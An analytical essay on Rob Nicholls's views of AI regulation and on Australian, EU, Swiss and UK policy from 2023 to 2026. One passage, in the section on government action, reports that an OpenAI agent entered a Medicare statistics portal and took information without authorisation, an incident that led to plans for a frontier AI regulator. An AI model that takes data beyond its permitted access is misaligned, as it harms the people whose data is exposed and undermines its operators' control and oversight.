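# Rob Nicholls on how strictly, and by what model, Australia should regulate AI

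## Who is Rob Nicholls, and what was Australia deciding?

Rob Nicholls is an Australian researcher in competition law and technology regulation. Since 2023 he has written about how Australia should govern artificial intelligence (AI), first at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), then at an association of marketers, and most recently at the University of Sydney. Over the same years the federal government asked the public about AI rules, proposed binding ones, dropped them, and in November 2026 announced a regulator for the most advanced models. His writing addresses whether AI needs its own law, which other country Australia should copy, and how strictly the law should regulate the largest technology companies.

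### From telecommunications to AI

According to The Media Online's undated biography, *Rob Nicholls*, Nicholls took his first degree in electronics and communications engineering at the University of Birmingham, and later an MA and a PhD at UNSW. He spent twelve years as a consultant at the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, some of that time as a partner. He also worked for another law firm, Webb Henderson, and for the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national competition and consumer regulator. He was Australia's Independent Telecommunications Adjudicator from 2012 to 2020, according to PYMNTS's *Rob Nicholls*.

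Nicholls came to AI late, after working on the regulation of markets, particularly those where a few firms control a network that everyone else needs. UNSW's list of his publications goes back to a 1999 conference paper on competition in internet connectivity, and includes work on mobile spectrum auctions in Hong Kong and competition in retail banking. In 2018 he began writing submissions with Katharine Kemp, who later co-signed his AI submissions, and the pair soon moved on to digital platforms. In a 2019 article, they called the government's response to the ACCC's platforms inquiry "a let down". The first title on the list to mention AI dates from 2021 and concerns its use in arbitration. In 2023 he was warning people about giving away work secrets to ChatGPT.

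Nicholls was an associate professor at the UNSW Business School, where he headed the Regulatory Laboratory (RegLab), a group studying regulators and the businesses they regulate. His biographies give no years for that job, but he was signing submissions from UNSW between July and October 2023. The adjudicator's post probably overlapped with his academic work, given his submissions with Kemp from 2018. In July 2024 the Association for Data-Driven Marketing and Advertising (ADMA) hired him as manager of regulatory and policy (Shapiro, 2024, *ADMA appoints Dr. Rob Nicholls as manager, regulatory and policy*).

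He stayed in academia after joining ADMA, and his jobs there and at the University of Sydney overlapped from at least September 2024. That month, two months after his ADMA appointment, the university republished his article *How well is the Australian government regulating social media?* (2024) with a note describing him as a senior research associate and "expert industry consultant" there. The biography in ADMA's *Rob Nicholls* also mentions his "current roles", in the plural, and puts UNSW in the past. The Org's *Rob Nicholls*, a staff directory entry and so weaker evidence, lists the ADMA job at 0.6 of full-time, alongside the Sydney post and a fellowship at the University of Technology Sydney. It is unclear whether or when the ADMA job ended. Ruminants' *Dr Rob Nicholls*, a podcast guest page, places him at Sydney's Centre for AI, Trust and Governance, the home of his 2026 reports.

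### In whose name he spoke

Nicholls's statements on AI are not all equally strong evidence of what he thinks, because he signed some with colleagues and wrote one for a trade body.

Nicholls's joint work came first. In 2023 he and four others responded to three government inquiries through the UNSW Allens Hub, a partnership between UNSW's law faculty and the law firm Allens. They sent *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023) to a federal inquiry in July; a submission from UNSW Allens Hub (2023) to a South Australian inquiry in August; and *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023) to a New South Wales inquiry in October. Lyria Bennett Moses, Katharine Kemp, Annabelle Lee, Kayleen Manwaring and Nicholls signed all three. Their names are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who wrote what.

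There are other clues to who drafted what. The argument against building law on a definition of AI cites two of Bennett Moses's own works, from 2013 and 2017. The preference for mandatory codes that regulators and industry write together looks more like Nicholls, who had published "The rise of regulatory co-design and the law" in 2022. This is guesswork about drafting. The argument about definitions was not Nicholls's invention, but he put his name to the whole text, and it is fair to hold him to it.

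The federal and New South Wales submissions also disclose that RegLab, the group Nicholls headed, was funded jointly by the UNSW Business School and external partners. They describe Google as the primary external partner, with supplementary research funding from the Commonwealth (the federal government). The authors added that they were giving their own views as researchers, not an institutional position.

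Google's funding is a reason to read the submissions with some care, but it is poor evidence that Google shaped them. Google had an obvious stake in how Australia regulated AI, and a large developer might well share the submissions' preference for existing law over a new AI statute. But the disclosure concerns the laboratory's general funding, gives no amount, and does not tie Google's money to the submissions. Much of what the five authors wanted would also have been unwelcome to a platform company: stricter privacy law, a ban on unfair trading practices, and compulsory codes where the industry had been writing its own.

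Nicholls's job at ADMA included speaking for the marketing industry. He was to deal with government on the use of data in marketing and help member companies adapt to new rules. Sarla Fernando, ADMA's director of regulatory and advocacy, told Shapiro that he would be "a fantastic voice to Government for the marketing industry". He wrote his 2025 article on AI regulation, which again favoured existing law, as part of his work for ADMA, whose members would have had to comply with any new statute. On its own, the article would be weak evidence of his private opinion. But he had signed the same general argument in 2023, a year before ADMA hired him, so his opinion cannot have come from the job.

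Nicholls's 2026 work is the most clearly his own, because he is the sole named author of three pieces. *Australia's Right to Regulate Technology* proposes licensing large digital platforms. A follow-up on registration, a simpler alternative, appears in the online collection of the University of Sydney's *Centre for AI, Trust and Governance*. Both concern platforms in general rather than AI specifically. In the third, a submission on the law protecting critical infrastructure, he objected that the law does not explicitly cover AI services, although Australian hospitals and financial firms depend on services hosted in the United States.

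The follow-up describes the licensing proposal as a report of the centre, which brings together more than 60 researchers, according to the University of Sydney's *About us* page. Its members do not all agree with Nicholls. Six of them wrote to the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, in October 2025, and Nicholls was not among the named authors. One of the six, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, has since publicly criticised the government for relying on existing law.

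### Three kinds of rule

Most of the dispute depends on three terms, which are easiest to understand through one example. Suppose a company sorts job applications with software that has learned from past hiring to give women lower scores.

A technology-specific law defines a technology, here AI, and imposes duties that apply to the company if its software meets the definition. The law may not cover the same bias if it comes from a scoring formula in a spreadsheet.

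Principles-based regulation states what a business must achieve and may leave the method open. For example, a rule might forbid employers to disadvantage applicants because of their sex. It would apply equally whether a neural network, a spreadsheet or a manager screened the applicants, and the employer would have to work out how to check for compliance. Such rules are binding, unlike Australia's AI ethics principles. The five people who wrote the 2023 submissions had little faith in those ethics principles and expected rules on what governments may buy to have far more effect.

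Under risk-based regulation, obligations grow with the harm a use of AI could cause. Screening software can keep someone from getting a job, so the company might have to test it, keep records and let a person review the results. The company would have few or no obligations for a program that corrects spelling in the job advertisement.

A single statute can be both technology-specific and risk-based, as the European Union's AI Act is. UNSW Allens Hub described the Act in October 2023, when it was nearly complete, as defining AI and then sorting its uses into minimal, limited, high and unacceptable risk. Someone can therefore support the grading by risk and still object to the definition, and anyone who treats "risk-based" and "AI Act" as synonyms will misread Nicholls badly.

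The hiring case, which the New South Wales submission went through, also shows why existing law is an incomplete answer. A machine-learning system can favour men without making being male a condition of getting the job, by giving weight to many things that correlate with being male. This makes the "requirement or condition" that discrimination law looks for hard to identify. Even where there is one, the employer can argue that using a generally helpful tool is reasonable. The law also does not require anyone to test the system for biased results. The five authors' remedy was to amend discrimination law to require such testing of any data-driven process, whether or not it uses AI. A government could instead put the testing duty in a new AI statute, and Australia was roughly choosing between these two approaches.

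### What the government did, 2023 to 2026

The federal government began consulting on the question in June 2023 with a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, and the July submission was a reply to it. In January 2024 the government published *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. The response reported that the largest group of submissions, about a fifth, came from people writing in a personal capacity, and it listed low trust and regulatory uncertainty among the things holding back the use of AI. The government then appointed a group of AI experts to advise on what to do next.

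The government made its firmest proposal of the period in September 2024. Its announcement, reproduced in Scimex's *Government proposes mandatory rules for high risk AI*, introduced a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which took effect at once, and a paper, open for comment until 4 October, that proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The guardrails included testing systems before release and monitoring them afterwards, ensuring a human could intervene, telling people when they are dealing with AI, and passing information along the supply chain. Daswin De Silva, a data scientist at La Trobe University, said the voluntary and mandatory versions were "pretty much the same", so businesses could see what they might soon have to do.

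The government left open which of three legal options it would use: add the guardrails to existing laws where needed, pass a framework law that would adapt existing laws across the economy, or pass a new AI-specific law, "for example, an Australian AI Act". Chennupati Jagadish, president of the Australian Academy of Science, welcomed the proposals, including an AI Act, and wanted quick progress. Shaanan Cohney, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, warned against following the EU, whose approach, in his view, had added cost without yet improving safety.

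The government passed none of the three. In its National AI Plan, released in December 2025, it said that existing Australian frameworks "can apply to AI and other emerging technologies", and it paired this with an AI Safety Institute and spending on data centres and training. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, noted that the government dropped the guardrails as Donald Trump's second presidency began. They were unimpressed by the replacement, arguing that it was still hard to work out who is responsible when an AI system causes harm, and that Australian courts had heard almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law.

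Policy began to reverse in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese launched an Office of AI in his department to coordinate new national standards on AI and its effects on areas such as energy, copyright and work (SBS News, *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call*, 2026).

The government did not yet know about the incident that would harden its policy. On 18 June an AI agent developed by the American company OpenAI had got into a public-facing statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and taken information without authorisation. OpenAI told the government in September and apologised for both the breach and the delay. On 10 November Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the regulator would enforce legislated standards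 on every company that wants to operate frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, in Australia. These companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, and report incidents quickly.

According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the AI Safety Institute would independently check the models, and companies that refused the checks or were slow to report would face penalties. The penalty amounts were still to come. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. One was to consider reforming criminal law, possibly with a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm.

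The November 2026 plan has a different target from the guardrails proposed in 2024. The 2024 paper was mainly about high-risk settings, so its guardrails could have applied to an ordinary employer with a biased hiring tool. The 2026 plan is aimed at the few companies that build or offer frontier models, and it is technology-specific because it depends on a definition of frontier AI. The employer with the hiring tool would still be subject mostly to the laws that applied in 2023.

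News coverage is little help in finding out what Nicholls thought of either proposal. Scimex collected reactions from 26 experts in the days around the September 2024 announcement, and he was not one of them. ABC News did not quote him on the new regulator. He may still have given his views elsewhere, since in September 2024 he was two months into a job that involved talking to government on an industry's behalf. His own publications are a better guide. In the first, the July 2023 submission, he took a side on an AI-specific law more than a year before the government listed one among its options.

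## Does he think AI needs its own law?

Nicholls mostly thinks it does not. In 2023 he and four co-authors argued that Australia should fix its general laws instead of writing a new one based on a definition of AI. But the fixes they asked for were extensive, and some of the rules they wanted were strict. In 2025 he made a version of the same argument under his own name for ADMA.

### The argument against defining AI

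The three 2023 submissions share most of their text, including an almost identical argument about definitions. UNSW Allens Hub told the federal inquiry that there is no single best definition of AI, because the right one depends on its purpose. A university planning a course needs a different definition from a legislator, whose definition is useful only if the harm in question comes from the kind of system it describes.

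The authors then went through the problems that the government's discussion paper had linked to AI, and argued that none of them matched the paper's definition of AI. People faked photographs long before deepfakes, and they can write disinformation without AI. Organisations have used ordinary statistics and stereotypes to justify decisions that hurt particular groups. An expert system, which applies rules written by people, can give false answers just as ChatGPT can, yet the discussion paper's definition left such systems out.

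Their main example was Robodebt, a federal scheme that averaged people's annual income across fortnights and used the result to demand welfare repayments that many of them did not owe. It produced errors on a huge scale with little accountability, two of the faults people now associate with AI. But a law confined to "AI systems" might not have covered it, because the software followed explicit instructions and did not learn from data.

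The authors concluded from this that a law tied to a definition of AI would miss harms that people already suffer and become outdated as the technology changed. They said governments should instead ask "how do we ensure that our laws operate appropriately and effectively", including where AI is involved.

They allowed exceptions, which they explained by comparison with human cloning. Australia prohibited particular techniques for producing human clones rather than the clones themselves, since banning clones would have outlawed one of every pair of identical twins. The ethical objection was to the techniques, so the law had to define them. Defining a technology works when the technology is itself the problem. They thought two uses of AI met this test: biometrics for mass identification, and weapons that autonomously select whom to kill. The regulator for frontier AI that the government announced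 in November 2026 is a harder case. The harm isn't specific to AI, since human hackers also break into government portals, but independent checks on a model only make sense if the law can define a model.

The argument works better against an AI law that replaces general reform than against one that adds to it. A law on AI bias could still be useful even though bias also exists without AI. The authors conceded that AI can speed up the production and targeting of disinformation. Speed and scale can justify extra duties even where the underlying wrong is old, just as Australia has special rules for heavy trucks although smaller vehicles can also kill people.

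### Repairs to four areas of law

The authors called for a full audit of Australian law, and in the meantime proposed changes in four areas.

They described the federal Privacy Act as "outdated and inadequate". They wanted a wider definition of personal information, partly so that organisations would guard against attacks that extract training data from a model or reveal whose data went into it. They also wanted the Act to require that any use of personal information be fair and reasonable, even if the person has consented. Under their proposals, companies could no longer make a service conditional on consent to unrelated uses. Businesses with turnover under $3 million would lose their exemption. People could sue without waiting for the privacy commissioner, and organisations would have to assess the privacy impact of high-risk activities before starting them.

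State law had gaps too. UNSW Allens Hub's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) pointed out that South Australia had no privacy statute. It also found a mistake in the New South Wales framework for assessing AI projects, which asked whether a system used information on "religious individuals". An atheist's views on religion are just as sensitive, so the framework should have asked whether the system collected anyone's religious views.

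In discrimination law, the hiring case shows how a sensible precaution can make things worse. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company that uses a model trained on its past hires, most of them men. The company deleted the "sex" variable before training as a precaution, but the model still learned to mark down career breaks and part-time work. It shortlists 200 of the men and 120 of the women.

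Deleting the variable for sex helps the company defend against a claim of direct discrimination, because the model never uses it. A rejected woman would have to argue indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking condition puts women at a disadvantage, and the company could then use the reasonableness defence. Deleting the variable also makes the gap hard to see, because staff can no longer simply compare 20% with 12%. So the authors wanted the law to reduce the incentive to delete it, as well as impose a duty to test.

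Administrative law, which governs decisions by officials, raised a different problem. The authors listed 18 federal statutes and regulations that let computer programs make official decisions. The Therapeutic Goods Act, for example, treats a program's decision as the decision of the department's secretary. Some provisions call for certification that the system is "functioning correctly", which makes little sense for a system designed to be right, say, 95% of the time, because it is functioning correctly even when it gets one case in twenty wrong. The authors wanted such laws to require testing, and explanations equivalent to the reasons an official must already give. They also wanted to stop departments from signing contracts that keep crucial elements of these systems secret. The requirements would apply to any program whose output counts as an official decision, including systems like Robodebt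 as well as neural networks.

The last area was consumer law. The Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading conduct, but a company can manipulate people without misleading them. The examples included dark patterns, which are website designs that exploit psychological biases, and insurers abroad that set prices by predicting how much a customer will tolerate before switching. Machine learning makes it cheaper to test these tricks and aim them at individuals. UNSW Allens Hub urged the New South Wales inquiry to support a ban on unfair trading practices, with both a general prohibition and specific ones.

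### Where the authors wanted firm rules

The authors would have banned AI outright as the main decision-maker in any process that needs careful human judgement and could result in significant harm or a burden on human rights. Their examples were lethal force by police or the military, and formal dispute resolution, which they wanted to leave to human judges and juries. This fits awkwardly with their objection to definitions, since a ban on AI judges seems to need a definition of AI. Parliament could avoid the difficulty by requiring that a human decide, which would also stop a program like Robodebt from acting as a judge.

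They wanted AI systems to be transparent only in some respects. A passenger in a self-driving car wants to know that the car is safe, but doesn't need a running explanation of its steering. A dating site can keep its matching method private. But they thought that in all cases people should have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine, and AI-generated images should carry a label.

They went further for government. Departments buying generative AI would have to obtain a model card, a readable document that explains what a model is for, what data went into it, how its developer evaluated it and where it is known to fail. The federal government would also have a duty to be a "model user" of AI, just as it must already be a model litigant in court. People could complain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman if the government fell short, and an ombudsman with AI expertise would handle complaints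 about private companies.

The federal discussion paper asked whether a risk-based approach should be voluntary, and the authors said it should not. They cited the industry's own codes on misinformation and disinformation, which they said suffered from long delays and from companies knowing far more than regulators. Making a voluntary code binding once a company breaches it doesn't solve this, because a regulator still has to watch for the breach. They preferred mandatory co-designed codes, because companies would have to share what they know while writing them. Other groups would also take part, and the codes would cover public and private organisations, and both developers and users of AI.

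UNSW Allens Hub also described how risk-based regulation might work for large language models, the systems behind chatbots:

1. An organisation reads the model card and works out what risks the model's known biases create for the intended use. It may decide to use another model.
2. If it fine-tunes the model, meaning that it trains the model further for a particular job, it must assess the new training data as well.
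3. A public body that fine-tunes a model should publish an accurate card together with the data and the resulting parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

This is a procedure for choosing and checking a model. It has no tiers of risk and no threshold at which duties begin, so it would need much more work before anyone could enforce it. Publishing the training data could also expose the personal information that the authors wanted to protect. Still, the procedure shows that Nicholls did not object to detailed rules about AI as such. The authors wanted statutes to state general principles, and subordinate legislation or guidance to explain what those principles mean for a given technology.

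### "A solid foundation"

By February 2025 Nicholls's emphasis had moved to existing law. In *Why Aussie businesses don’t need to wait for AI regulation* (2025), he told marketers that consumer protection, privacy, competition and discrimination law already gave them a "solid foundation" for using AI responsibly. He thought new rules were almost certain but worried that an "over-engineered" framework would discourage businesses from experimenting or lead them to move AI operations offshore.

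Nicholls gave no example of a company that had moved or planned to. The danger also depends on how Parliament writes the rules, because a company gains little by moving its servers to Singapore if the rules still apply when it serves Australian customers.

He argued more convincingly that regulators can enforce principles-based rules. "Principles do not mean voluntary", he wrote. For example, the ban on misleading conduct applies to a claim generated by AI as much as to one written by a copywriter.

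"Solid" is harder to reconcile with what he signed in 2023, when he and his co-authors said that discrimination law fails to protect people against many kinds of algorithmic bias and that the Privacy Act was inadequate. The claim would hold if Parliament had since fixed these laws, but on privacy it had only begun to. UNSW Allens Hub reported in October 2023 that the government had accepted versions of most of the co-authors' proposals and expected to release draft legislation in 2024. The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act, which Parliament passed late in 2024, created a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy and a duty to disclose certain automated decisions in privacy policies. Neither was in force when Nicholls wrote. The Act left out the fair and reasonable test, the new definitions of personal information and consent, and the end of the small-business exemption. On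 the disclosure duty, Nicholls and his co-authors had already said that notices alone were not enough.

In the article, Nicholls mentioned none of the 2023 repairs, and he suggested that voluntary governance frameworks could give businesses clarity, whereas in 2023 he had wanted mandatory codes. Some of this probably reflects whom he was writing for. The article is defensible as advice, since marketers need to know that the law already applies, and he recommended bias checks, human oversight and clear accountability. Treating existing law as a foundation also leaves room for more law.

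### Consumer law as AI law

One of the 2023 repairs reached Parliament. In early February 2026, Treasury published a draft ban on unfair trading practices, meaning conduct that unreasonably manipulates consumers or distorts their decisions to their detriment. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 58, 2025-26*, the ACCC had argued for years that the existing prohibitions didn't cover some harmful practices, especially online.

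The bill does not depend on a definition of AI, but it matters a good deal for AI. Weatherall and Zeng (2026), in *Unfair trading practices*, noted that the government was relying on existing law, including the Australian Consumer Law, to protect people from AI's harms, and had promised to fill any gaps. If Australia relies on consumer law instead of an AI statute, gaps in that law will weaken its AI policy.

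Nicholls (2026), in *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026*, raised four concerns about the draft. That does not necessarily mean he opposed the ban, which he had supported in 2023. ADMA did not think the ban was needed, and told marketers in *Unfair Trading Practices Bill 2026* that there was "no clear gap in existing laws". This is nearly the opposite of what Nicholls had signed in 2023, and a good reason not to treat the association's opinions as his.

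Nicholls also favoured amending existing law in his *Submission on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 review* (2026). He listed AI services as a gap in the Act, alongside content delivery networks, the servers that companies use to deliver websites quickly. One such network failed in June 2021 and disabled three of Australia's four major banks for four hours. Naming AI services in the Act would require some definition of them, but only as one item in a general law on critical infrastructure.

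Nicholls also thinks consumer law is stronger than many people realise. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent over the addictive design of Instagram and YouTube. Asked on the Ruminants podcast what this meant for Australia, he said an Australian claimant would have an easier case. Under the Australian Consumer Law, a manufacturer or importer is strictly liable for harm from a defective product, so the claimant would not have to prove negligence. The law counts software as a good. In his view, a social media app that causes addiction is therefore defective, much like a toaster that shocks its owner. He gave such a case "a good prospect of success", though he expected modest damages and thought it would have to be a class action.

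Nicholls's argument is weakest where it infers a defect from addiction. He reasoned that nobody would supply a product designed to be harmful, so the harm must come from a design fault. The companies would presumably answer that the features worked as intended and that most users came to no harm, and he accepted that expert witnesses would have to argue the point.

He was talking about social media apps, and the theory would not apply neatly to AI. He said that it would fail for someone who used Instagram through a web browser, because the web version is a service and not a good. The same reasoning might let someone sue over a chatbot they had downloaded as an app but not over the same chatbot in a browser. Even with the app, the company could say that the fault lay in a model running on its own servers. Liability would then depend on how the software reached the user and not on the harm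 it did. Nicholls and his co-authors had found much the same flaw in laws built on a definition of AI.

### The case for an AI Act

Other Australian researchers looked at the same gaps and wanted a new statute. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, a submission by 13 researchers on the mandatory guardrails, Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) agreed with the government that current law and its enforcement were not fit for the distinct risks of AI. Their main reason was that most Australian laws offer a remedy after someone has broken them, and few explicitly require an organisation to reduce the risk of harm beforehand. They wanted an AI Act to impose the guardrails across the economy, with possible exceptions for heavily regulated sectors, and a central body to keep the system up to date.

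The two groups agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. The five authors had complained in 2023 that there was no duty to test a hiring model, and that omission is a good example of what the 13 were describing. But the five wanted to put the duty in discrimination law, while the 13 wanted it in a single statute covering high-risk AI in every field.

Angus and colleagues had a good answer to the worry that a definition of AI soon goes out of date. The Act would be brief, and the government would set the details, including what counts as high-risk, through binding instruments that it could change without a new Act. But unless the definition were very broad, the law would still not cover programs that follow explicit instructions, such as Robodebt.

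Much then depends on whether Parliament will pass the amendments. The five authors' plan needed changes to at least four areas of law, and progress so far has been slow. Treasury was consulting on unfair trading practices in August 2023, but the bill didn't reach Parliament until 1 April 2026. Hunter and Ta (2026), in *‘Don’t be a jerk laws’ introduced into Parliament*, wrote that it would take effect on 1 July 2027 if passed, almost four years after that consultation. An AI Act might have been quicker, since it would have needed only one bill, but the government gave up on the guardrails before introducing any.

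## Which country's model does he want Australia to follow?

Nicholls doesn't want Australia to copy any country. In 2023 he and his four co-authors recommended an approach that a group of Swiss researchers had proposed. In 2025, writing for ADMA, he suggested a middle course "possibly aligned with the UK government's approach". Switzerland had no general AI law in 2023, nor did the UK in 2025.

### The EU Act and the Swiss alternative

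The EU AI Act bans uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour. High-risk uses are legal but come with duties. *Is a light touch regulation of AI in Australia feasible?* (Bentley, 2024) lists recruitment, credit assessment, healthcare and border control among the high-risk uses. Limited-risk uses mostly require transparency, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot. Most uses carry minimal risk, and the Act does not regulate them.

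The UNSW Allens Hub told the New South Wales inquiry that the Act "undoubtedly has merits", but did not list them. The Hub objected that the Act starts from a definition of AI, but it did not object to grading uses by risk.

They suggested that Australia "could perhaps look to some of the thinking in Switzerland". Each submission's opening summary was firmer and listed "the advantages of the Swiss over the EU approach".

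The source for this was the Digital Society Initiative's *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which is a position paper, not Swiss government policy. Sixteen people, most of them academics, wrote it after a three-day workshop funded by the University of Zurich. Two of the 16 represented the Swiss branch of an advocacy group, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper*, the web page that the Australian submissions cited. Three federal officials attended the workshop but are not among the authors.

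The Swiss authors wrote about "algorithmic systems" rather than AI, to include other technologies with the same effects. That wording would probably have covered Robodebt. They rejected a general "AI law" and wanted Switzerland to adapt its existing laws selectively, with extra rules for sectors such as medical devices and vehicles. They thought a new interpretation of an existing rule would often be enough.

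Their proposals were not especially lenient:

- People should know when they are dealing with an algorithmic system, and a public register should show where government uses one.
- A new equal treatment law should bind private companies, because Swiss law mostly prohibits discrimination only by the state.
- Product liability law should cover software, and manufacturers should remain responsible for later updates.
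- Regulators that approve a product should review it again when the software changes significantly.
- Switzerland should consider banning or suspending social scoring and facial recognition for mass surveillance.

Several of these resemble parts of the EU Act. The two models differ more in which statute contains the duty than in how strict it is.

One Swiss proposal would have done little for the hiring case. It would have reversed the burden of proof, so that once a rejected applicant had shown some evidence of discrimination, the company would have to prove that it had not relied on a protected characteristic. But a company that had deleted the "sex" variable could argue that it had not relied on sex, even if its model still marked women down for career breaks. Nicholls and his co-authors proposed a duty to test, which would be more likely to reveal the problem.

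### The middle course

In a February 2025 article, Nicholls compared the EU, the US and the UK, and did not mention Switzerland. He noted that the EU Act "has been criticised for undue complexity and rigidity", but did not name the critics or give an example. He wrote that the White House favoured light-touch regulation and that changes in American policy were unpredictable, though he also counted US state laws among the guardrails governments were putting in place. He wrote that the UK was looking for a course between the EU and the US, and that Australia "may wish" to find its own.

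His first reason for not copying another country was that Australia has a smaller economy, with a few large companies dominating many markets, so rules could burden local businesses too much. This is a better argument for light rules than for different ones. Suppose a software company must spend $400,000 to meet the AI rules in each market where it sells. That is 1% of $40 million in European sales but 20% of $2 million in Australian sales, so the company might skip Australia. If Australia accepted the work already done for Europe, the company would avoid most of the Australian expense.

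Nicholls also argued that Australian regulation tends to be principles-based, and that a rigid framework would fit it badly. That is a reason not to copy the EU Act word for word, but Parliament could still write an Australian AI Act as a short list of principles.

His third reason was that there were "no clear international norms" to follow. This was true in early 2025, and it made waiting sensible if existing law could regulate AI adequately in the meantime.

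Nicholls had some support from inside the EU. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, helped negotiate the Act. In Capital Brief's *The lessons Australia must learn from the EU's sweeping AI curbs*, an interview from the weeks after the government proposed its guardrails, he advised Australia to use existing laws where possible. He thought the EU had got carried away treating everything as new and had not checked what 116 other laws already covered. His role in making the Act gives his criticism more weight than the unattributed criticism in Nicholls's article.

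### How the EU Act has fared

The EU has started to enforce its Act but has postponed the part most relevant to Australia's debate. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the dates. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, since August 2025. Most of the remaining rules took effect on 2 August 2026, when enforcement also began. But the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment do not start until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products not until 2 August 2028.

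An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, caused the delay. Parliament approved it in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval at the end of that month.

One cause was a shortage of technical standards. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Without a standard, it has to work out for itself what compliance involves. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline in August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

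This supports Nicholls's caution about the Act, but it also raises a difficulty for his own proposals. He and his co-authors wanted guidelines that point to international standards as a way of complying, and his 2025 article suggested that regulators could take a company's use of standards into account. An Australian law built on broad principles would need the same kind of technical detail, although its principles would bind companies while that detail was being written.

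Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes the complexity argument more fully than Nicholls did. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the EU's 2026 changes were "more cosmetic than real", postponing the problem without solving it.

"Rigidity" is harder to defend, since the EU amended the Act within two years of publishing it. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from a research project, the amendments simplified duties for smaller organisations and added restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent. Lawmakers could evidently both loosen and tighten the Act. Still, if Australia had copied the original timetable, it might have had to legislate its own delay.

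The Swiss approach has also had problems. Swissinfo reported a claim, made at a conference in Bern, that some car insurers use AI models that charge young men more if their surnames are not typically Swiss. Representatives of two commissions called for urgent action on algorithmic discrimination. Swissinfo contrasted Switzerland with the EU, where the law requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce bias. The EU has postponed that duty, among others. Neither selective reform nor a comprehensive Act protects anyone until its rules are in force.

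### What became of the British option

Britain did not turn its middle course into a law that Australia could align with. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that common international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government had set no timetable for such a bill. Companies that use AI in the UK must still comply with data protection, equality, consumer and sector-specific law. These are similar to the Australian laws that Nicholls lists as already applying.

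The government was under pressure to do more. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights listed uncertain liability and the lack of effective remedies among the problems with existing protections (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). It called for comprehensive legislation with duties in proportion to risk. In its November reply, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators.

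*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that AI minister Kanishka Narayan argued existing law had effectively banned superintelligence in the UK, partly because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but this does not amount to a ban. Copyright law also does little to restrict models trained abroad. In a case against the developer Stability AI, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim over training after accepting that there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

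The UK may still get some firm powers over AI companies through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which the government proposed adding a clause in October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Burnham accepted that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

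If Australia had followed the UK after February 2025, it would have relied mostly on existing laws and regulators, as its National AI Plan did anyway. Australia announced a frontier AI regulator in November 2026, so it is now planning a more specific regime than the UK has adopted.

The two countries may still converge. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on AI safeguards at their November 2027 summit, including incident reporting and independent evaluation of risks, and Australia's plan includes both. An agreement would establish some of the international norms that Nicholls found missing. But it would mainly cover the most advanced systems, whereas he was writing for companies that use AI in marketing.

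Australia had even less to copy from the US. Breese noted in October 2026 that laws on superintelligence had been proposed in the US, the UK and the EU, but that no country had one. Nicholls was right not to base Australian policy on what the US might eventually decide.

### Companies that sell into Europe

The best argument against a separate Australian model is that many companies will have to follow EU rules anyway. Bentley, the vice-chancellor of Federation University Australia, pointed out in January 2024 that the EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to systems that affect people there. The EU was Australia's third-largest trading partner. He concluded that Australia's approach "will have to be similar".

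A Sydney company that sells hiring software in Paris, for example, will have to meet the EU's duties for high-risk systems from December 2027. If Australia requires different tests and records, the company will have to pay for both sets. An Australian law modelled on the EU Act could let it use the same ones in both places.

The Swiss paper answers this, although the Australian submissions did not quote the answer. It accepts that Swiss companies selling into the EU would have to comply with EU law, but sees no reason to impose the same requirements on companies that sell only at home. It favours leaving those companies more room, for example by prohibiting discrimination in general terms instead of prescribing how to manage risk and data quality.

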